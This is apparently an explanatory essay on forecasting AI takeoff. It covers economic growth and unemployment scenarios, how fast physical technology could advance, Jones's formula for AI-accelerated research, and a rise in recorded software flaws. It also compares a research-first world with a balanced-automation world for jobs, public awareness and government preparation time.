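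In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and wages for other work, such as construction, are 34% higher. Even at that growth rate, output would take five years to double, too slow to meet Christiano's four-year test.

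Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so employment data from 2026 can't show which one is under way. The model also leaves out robots and most of the feedback from automated research, so it is more useful for forecasting office work over the next few years than for forecasting what happens after takeoff.

### Science and physical technology

Cotra prefers to measure how fast people and AI together improve physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the pace of the past 20 years, the fields would then make in each calendar year.

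In Cotra's fast picture, automated AI research produces vastly superhuman AI within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The new AI then needs only days, weeks or months to create technology that would have taken people centuries. In the slow picture, AI can't keep accelerating until robots and automated factories also build its chips and power plants. Physical progress speeds up before AI can replace scientists entirely, so outsiders see the change coming, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect neither, because they think automated science would only speed up progress modestly or stop it from slowing.

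The difference between fast and slow technological progress matters most for security and war. If physical technology advances by centuries in a few months, a country with a six-month lead in AI could gain weapons that no rival could resist. If it advances slowly, the same lead would give a much smaller advantage.

According to Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how much the other tasks hold up the work. Jones finds that making AI 1% better at the tasks it already does speeds up progress by 1% times the machines' share of research spending. If that share is 20%, progress is only 0.2% faster.

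Jones's formula gives an idea of how much research AI must do in the fast picture. Suppose AI does its share for free and a laboratory spends its whole budget on the rest. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, AI must do 99% of the work to produce 100 years of progress in one year. If tasks can partly replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 90% is enough. These figures assume the laboratory can buy unlimited human labour and equipment at today's prices. If every field tried this at once, prices would rise and AI would have to do more.

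An AI that is superhuman at AI research but can't run a chemistry experiment might do little to improve batteries directly. It could still lead to rapid progress indirectly, by designing AI that can operate laboratories or that needs far fewer experiments. A forecast of physical technology has to include the time these steps take, but a forecast of AI software can ignore it.

### Security

Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but can cause harm sooner. A firm needs many different tasks to go right before it can sell a product, but an attacker needs to break only one of them. An AI that is superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else might add only 1% to output and still be able to attack the financial system.

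Software flaws are the first large example. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays the same, the number rises with the total. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, compared with fewer than 700 if the same share applied in 2025. But if AI had helped attackers as much as it helped the people who report flaws, the share might have risen. Defenders also benefit from finding flaws first, if someone fixes them and users install the updates.

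Neither output nor a general score would have revealed this change. Forecasting security risks requires tests of how well AI finds and exploits flaws, and records of how quickly people repair them.

### Two worlds with the same general score

Suppose a general score is the average of AI's ability at AI research and at office work, and that 100 on either means full automation. In two imaginary worlds, the general score is 80 at the start of 2028. In the research-first world, AI scores 100 at research and 60 at office work, and it fully automates office work at the start of 2031. In the other world, AI scores 80 at both and fully automates both at the start of 2030.

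Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a rough estimate of growth. Free cognitive work raises output by 19% if *σ* is 0.3 and by 50% if it is 0.5. Suppose normal growth is 2%, and firms in the second world take five years to reorganise, starting in 2028 because AI can already do many office tasks by then. In the research-first world, firms can't start until 2031, but they finish in two years because much better AI helps them.

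| | Research three years earlier | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates its own research | Start of 2028 | Start of 2030 |
| AI automates office work | Start of 2031 | Start of 2030 |
| Yearly growth, 2028 to 2030 | About 2% | 6–11% |
| Yearly growth, 2031 and 2032 | 11–25% | 6–11% |

Economic growth looks normal for three years in the research-first world because AI research is a tiny part of the economy. If the first doubling of software quality takes six months, as in the earlier example of returns to research, software becomes about 13 times better by 2031 with *r* at 0.7 and about 500 times better with *r* at 1.2, but official statistics would show almost none of this improvement. In the second world, growth is already at least double its usual rate before AI can automate its own research.

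Jobs follow the same pattern. In the research-first world, a few thousand people lose research jobs in 2028, and most are rich enough to cope. Office workers then face several years' worth of disruption in two years. In the second world, firms cut or change office jobs steadily from 2028, which gives workers more time to retrain and governments a chance to learn which policies help.

**Public awareness** of rapid AI progress would come late in the research-first world. People would hear AI companies claim extraordinary progress, but their jobs would seem safe and sceptics could point to ordinary growth figures. In the second world, millions of people would know from their own work that AI was advancing quickly, and politicians would probably be under pressure to act before 2030.

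**Time to prepare** depends on what governments track. In the research-first world, a government that tracked research inside AI companies would have three years to prepare for the loss of office jobs, while one that waited for unemployment to rise would have almost none. Preparing for dangerous AI is harder in this world because AI automates its own research two years sooner and with little public attention. In the second world, the government gets two years of obvious warning but has to deal with mass unemployment and accelerating AI at the same time.

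Late 2026 looks more like the lead-up to the research-first world, with faster progress inside at least one AI company and ordinary productivity growth outside. But the gap may be much shorter than three years. The AI Futures Project expects only months between a superhuman AI researcher and an AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In that case, even a government that watched the right measure would have little time to act.
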